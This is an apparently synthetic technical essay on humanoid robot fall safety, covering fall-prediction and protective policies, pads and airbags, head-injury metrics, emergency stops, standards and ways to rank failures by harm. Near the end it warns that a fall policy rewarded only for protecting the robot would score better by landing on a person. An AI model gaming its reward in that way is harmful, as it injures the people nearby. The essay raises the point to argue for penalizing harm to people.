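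On the real G1, SafeFall reduced the largest impulse within 0.1 seconds, measured by motion capture, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, or by 22%, compared with motors that only resist motion. This is consistent with the 18% reduction in simulated impulse. A softer landing spreads the same momentum over more time, which lowers the force much more than the impulse. The absolute values are puzzling, because a 35 kg rod lands with a momentum of about 108 newton-seconds, less than a third of the measured impulse without SafeFall. The percentage is therefore more useful than the values, but the paper doesn't say how many falls it is based on.

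In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained a G1 on pushes and broken leg motors without showing it how to fall. The policy learned to brace with bent arms that form a triangle with the ground. With an earlier reward for bracing, the robot had pushed its arms out straight, which would probably have broken real joints. In simulation, cutting all motor torque gave the highest contact forces, the most kinetic energy in the body parts and the hardest blows against the joints' end stops. An ordinary walking policy caused higher contact forces than holding a fixed pose, as in the SafeFall tests. The learned policy had the lowest forces and energies but hit the end stops slightly harder than the fixed pose did.

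Both projects switch to a special policy once the robot is falling. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* presents FIRM, a single policy that tries to avoid the fall, softens it and gets the robot up again. It learned from five human falls, which the team expanded in simulation. They also joined early parts of falls to later parts of recoveries, so that the policy would not treat every wobble as a fall. The robot landed more softly with FIRM than with no motor torque, but the gain over simpler versions of the same method was small. The peak force inside the joints was 41.2 newtons with FIRM and 42.4 with a version that closely followed the human falls, with standard deviations of about 18.

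### When to stop fighting for balance

A robot that braces too late hits the floor unprotected, and one that braces too early gives up a balance it could have kept. Meng and colleagues trained versions of their predictor that differ in how early they warn. The table adds the state of a 1.3 m rod at the moment of warning, assuming that it tips over from rest:

| Warning before impact | Stable states misread as falls | Lean of the rod | Capture point ahead of the feet |
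|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 s | 0.04% | 35° | 63 cm |
| 0.41 s | 0.06% | 24° | 47 cm |
| 0.70 s | 0.16% | 9° | 19 cm |

A warning of 0.70 seconds gives the protective policy plenty of time to arrange the limbs. But a capture point 19 cm ahead is within an ordinary step, so many of these robots could still have stayed upright.

The false-alarm rates are also less reassuring than they sound. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so a rate of 0.06% amounts to one false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors are spread evenly. Each false alarm would throw a stable robot to the floor. The rate in quiet walking is probably much lower, since the team measured the 0.06% on disturbed runs that ended in falls, and errors tend to come in clusters. The predictor raised no false alarms in push tests on the real robot.

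The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot recovers if it keeps fighting, $H_f$ the harm if it fights and falls anyway, and $H_b$ the harm of a braced fall. Bracing is better when

$$p < 1 - \frac{H_b}{H_f}.$$

If harm is proportional to the contact forces in the SafeFall table, the ratio of braced to unbraced harm is 1,279/4,036, and the robot should brace whenever its chance of recovery is below 68%. The threshold is lower if the robot would fall on someone. Bracing may then do little to reduce the person's injuries, so the ratio approaches 1 and the robot should keep trying to recover even when it is unlikely to succeed, provided that its recovery steps don't also take it into the person.

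### Pads and airbags

A body that lands at speed $v$ and stops evenly over a distance $d$ decelerates at $v^2/2d$. From 7.1 m/s, stopping within 2.5 cm produces about 100 g (100 times gravity), and stopping within 11 cm produces 23 g. Researchers at the Japanese institute AIST measured similar values for HRP-2Kai, a humanoid 1.71 m tall that weighs 65 kg. According to IEEE Spectrum, an unprotected stand-in for the robot decelerated at 82 to 113 g when it hit a sports mat. Knee and hip pads lowered this to about 60 g, and a motorcyclist's airbag vest to 23 g. The vest inflates in about 0.2 seconds, so a 0.41-second warning would be more than enough. When the real HRP-2Kai fell with an airbag, its computer froze and a neck link bent, but the rest survived.

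Airbags have to be replaced or recharged after each fall. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead fitted PM01, a 42 kg humanoid, with reusable pads that are soft to the touch and stiffen on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m, a 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. They used 1,300 simulated falls to decide where to place the pads, and most of the hard impacts in those falls were on the sides of the body.

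The real robot broke after one or two dynamic falls without pads. With pads, it survived more than 30, as well as a tumble down stairs and a power cut in the middle of a flip. Pressure-sensitive film on its surface recorded a median of 19.5 megapascals without pads and 11.3 with them. The film barely registers pressures below 10 megapascals, so the median leaves out most of the gently loaded surface. A more informative measure is the area above 10 megapascals, which shrank by 79%, from 675 to 143 square centimetres. The cameras and laser scanner remain exposed, and nobody has tested how the pads age.

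The team also dropped the robot onto pressure-sensitive film on the floor and swung its arm against a punching bag. The pads lowered the peak pressure on the bag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. This suggests that a person hit by the arm would have fewer cuts and bruises, but the film did not measure head acceleration or chest compression.

### How a blow injures the head

Car-safety engineers rate a blow to the head with the head injury criterion (HIC):

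$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1<t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and the score is the highest value the formula gives for any interval of up to 36 milliseconds in the version used below. An acceleration of 100 g for 10 milliseconds scores 1,000, long a common limit in car tests. Spreading the same change in speed over 20 milliseconds lowers the score to 354, which is why padding helps.

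Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, hit dummy heads with robot arms weighing 14 to 2,350 kg. They concluded that a blunt blow to a head that is free to move is very unlikely to be life-threatening at speeds up to about 2 m/s, however heavy the robot. The head weighs only about 4 kg, so a heavy robot knocks it away before most of the robot's mass can add to the blow. An effective mass of 17 kg at the point of contact already produces 90% of the largest possible force. Facial bones are weaker and may break at 0.5 to 1 m/s under the study's cautious assumptions.

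A falling humanoid can move at well over 2 m/s. The effective mass at the top of a falling rod is a third of its total mass, or 23 kg for the 70 kg robot, which is enough to produce 92% of the largest possible force. The heaviest arm scored 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, consistent with growth as the 2.5th power of speed. If that growth continues, a very heavy body would score about 1,250 at 7.1 m/s. For an effective mass of 23 kg, the simple spring model that Haddadin and colleagues use to explain the impact gives about 950. This is a long extrapolation, but it puts a fall near the limit for car crashes.

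The speed of the blow also depends on who is struck. If the robot's head hits something at height $h$, its speed is

$$v = \sqrt{3g\,(L-h)}.$$

When a 1.7 m tall robot tips over, its head hits a standing adult's head, 1.6 m above the floor, at 1.7 m/s. It hits a child's head, 1 m above the floor, at 4.5 m/s, and someone lying down at nearly 7.1 m/s, the speed at which it reaches the floor. Haddadin's finding covers only the initial blow to a standing adult.

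Haddadin and colleagues left later impacts, such as a person's head striking the ground, to future work. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022) examined them with a service robot that drove into dummies at 3.1 m/s. The child's risk of serious injury was 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult had a 33% risk of a broken shin. Both also risked severe head injuries from being knocked to the ground. Lowering the speed below 1.5 m/s or adding absorbent material could bring these risks under 5%.

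### Pinned to the floor

The head injury criterion offers little reassurance if the person cannot move away. If the robot presses a bone of stiffness $K$ against the floor, the bone has to absorb the energy of the effective mass $m_e$, so the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{K\,m_e}.$$

For the upper jaw, Haddadin and colleagues use a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre and a breaking force of 660 newtons. At 2 m/s, the formula gives 2.2 kilonewtons for an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg and 5.2 kilonewtons for one of 67 kg. Their simulations gave 2.2 and 5.1 kilonewtons. For the head of the falling 70 kg robot, the formula gives 10.8 kilonewtons, 16 times the breaking force. The formula no longer holds once the bone breaks, but it shows that the same robot reaches the breaking force at only 0.43 m/s.

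A fallen robot's weight is a danger even after it stops moving. The 2006 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 allowed people and robots to work together if the static force stayed below 150 newtons, or if the robot met a limit on speed or power. Haddadin and colleagues considered these limits much too strict for blunt impacts. But a motionless 70 kg robot weighs 687 newtons, so even half of that on someone's chest is more than twice the old force limit. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing machine of over 60 kg could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

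A robot that gets up by itself creates another hazard. FIRM takes about 2.4 seconds to stand up in simulation. It has no cameras or touch sensors, so it would push off from a person the same way it pushes off from the floor.

Limits on walking speed do little to reduce the damage from a fall. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. A 70 kg robot walking at that speed has 9 J of kinetic energy, while its fall releases 584 J.

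### Why an emergency stop can cause the fall

The emergency stop on an industrial arm usually either switches off the motors at once and engages the brakes (Category 0) or brings the arm to rest under control before switching off the motors (Category 1). Both make an arm on a fixed base safer, because the arm stays where it stopped.

A humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. If the power goes and the joints are free, the legs buckle. If brakes lock the joints, the robot may remain standing if it was still and on both feet, but in mid-stride it topples like a rigid rod. The person who presses the stop button is often close by, possibly because the robot was already behaving strangely. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, quotes Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore on what happens when a humanoid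 loses power: "It can fall over and crush you." The report, which Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* dates to 4 July 2026, adds that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (91 kg).

A controlled stop is safer if the robot can still carry it out. The robot finishes its step, then kneels or squats before switching off. This takes about a second or more and relies on the battery, sensors and software, any of which may be the reason for the stop. The founder of Neura Robotics told the Journal that its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, is meant to try to regain its balance after a fault, such as an unresponsive knee, and to collapse onto itself if that fails. The Journal's report includes no test results.

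Designers can prepare for both brief and lasting losses of motor power. The real G1 with FIRM stayed up after half a second without torque, so a brief power failure need not end in a fall. If the motors stay without power, the protective policies are useless because they need torque to move the arms. Pads and an airbag with its own trigger and gas cartridge still work. A tester should therefore cut the power at every point in the stride, as in the disconnection test for remote operators, and record where the robot lands.

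### How often do humanoids fall on people?

Humanoid makers told the Journal that they knew of no case in which their robots had seriously hurt or killed anyone. Many of these robots still work apart from people. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory, for instance, operate inside a Plexiglas cage.

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, counted 126 hazardous events with humanoids and sorted them into twelve types. The most common was "Fall onto human", with 18 events (14%), followed by blows from an arm or the torso, with 15. The events came from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Wen and a hired annotator labelled them separately and agreed closely on the warning signs before the events.

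These figures do not measure how often accidents happen, because the 14% depends on which papers and videos Wen selected, and each source seems to have supplied one event, since there are as many sources as events. More usefully, in about 73% of the events, at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This window is longer than SafeFall's warning time, and the overlap supports testing disturbances in combination.

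### The standard under way

ISO 25785-1, the planned safety standard for balancing robots, was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO notes in its definition of these robots that they could become unstable without power. Work on the standard officially began in May 2025, and publication was planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). By February 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

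The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover homes, stages or street festivals, or robots that rely entirely on an operator to control their speed and direction. Most of the public incidents described earlier would therefore be outside its scope.

Prather and Keller's report for an IEEE study group calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards. It proposes that ASTM develop the test methods, IEEE the performance measures and ISO the safety thresholds. A fall test would need all three, because a threshold for acceptable harm can't be applied without an agreed way to make the robot fall and measure the landing.

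### Ranking failures by severity

A search that maximizes the probability of a fall treats a slow slump onto an empty floor and a backward fall onto a colleague as equal. To tell them apart, the tester can score each failure by the harm it would do to people:

$$H = \sum_i P_i\,R_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that someone is where body part $i$ strikes, and $R_i$ is the risk of serious injury if it hits them. The direction of the fall affects $P_i$, and energy, speed and pinning affect $R_i$. The adversary searches for the disturbance within its budget that gives the highest expected $H$.

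The following invented failures of a 70 kg robot show how the ranking changes. For simplicity, the score is the energy multiplied by the chance that someone is in the way.

| Failure | Energy | Chance of a person in the way | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff forward fall in an empty aisle | 584 J | 1% | 6 |
| Backward fall at a packing bench | 400 J | 30% | 120 |
| Collapse onto the knees at the same bench | 250 J | 10% | 25 |
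| Robot stays up, but a 5 kg arm swings out at 5 m/s | 63 J | 60% | 38 |

The stiff forward fall releases the most energy and comes last. The swinging arm comes second, although the robot never falls. Energy is only a rough proxy for injury. Haddadin and colleagues cite tests on cadaver heads in which fractures began at about 50 J, so the arm could do serious harm if most of its energy went into a skull. A better score would use separate risk curves for the head, chest and legs, for adults and children, and for people who are free to move or pinned. The current score also leaves out how often each failure occurs.

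Damage to the robot should be ranked separately from harm to people. SafeFall's weights count a 10-newton touch on a hand as much as 10,000 newtons on a shin, so an adversary that used them would mostly find falls that scrape the hands. Protecting the robot can also conflict with protecting people. Landing on a person lowers the contact forces on the robot, so a policy trained only to protect the robot would earn more reward by falling on someone. Current policies can't do this on purpose because they don't use cameras. Meng and colleagues want to add vision so that their robot can fall safely on stairs and ledges, and Shi, Lyu and Wang want theirs to use nearby objects. Once a falling robot can choose where to land, its training has to include people and penalize hitting them.

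Simulated contact forces are risky for a search to maximise. Meng and colleagues had to filter out enormous false forces that arose where the shapes of neighbouring body parts overlapped slightly, and an adversary rewarded for high forces would learn to produce these errors. The speed and effective mass of each part just before contact are more reliable, and testers can calculate injury risk from them afterwards.

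Replaying each fall with a dummy takes a modest amount of extra simulation. A tester can vary the dummy's direction (8 options), distance (3) and form (a standing adult, a crouching adult or a child), which makes 72 cases per fall. A simulator with 4,096 parallel robots can check 56 falls in one batch.
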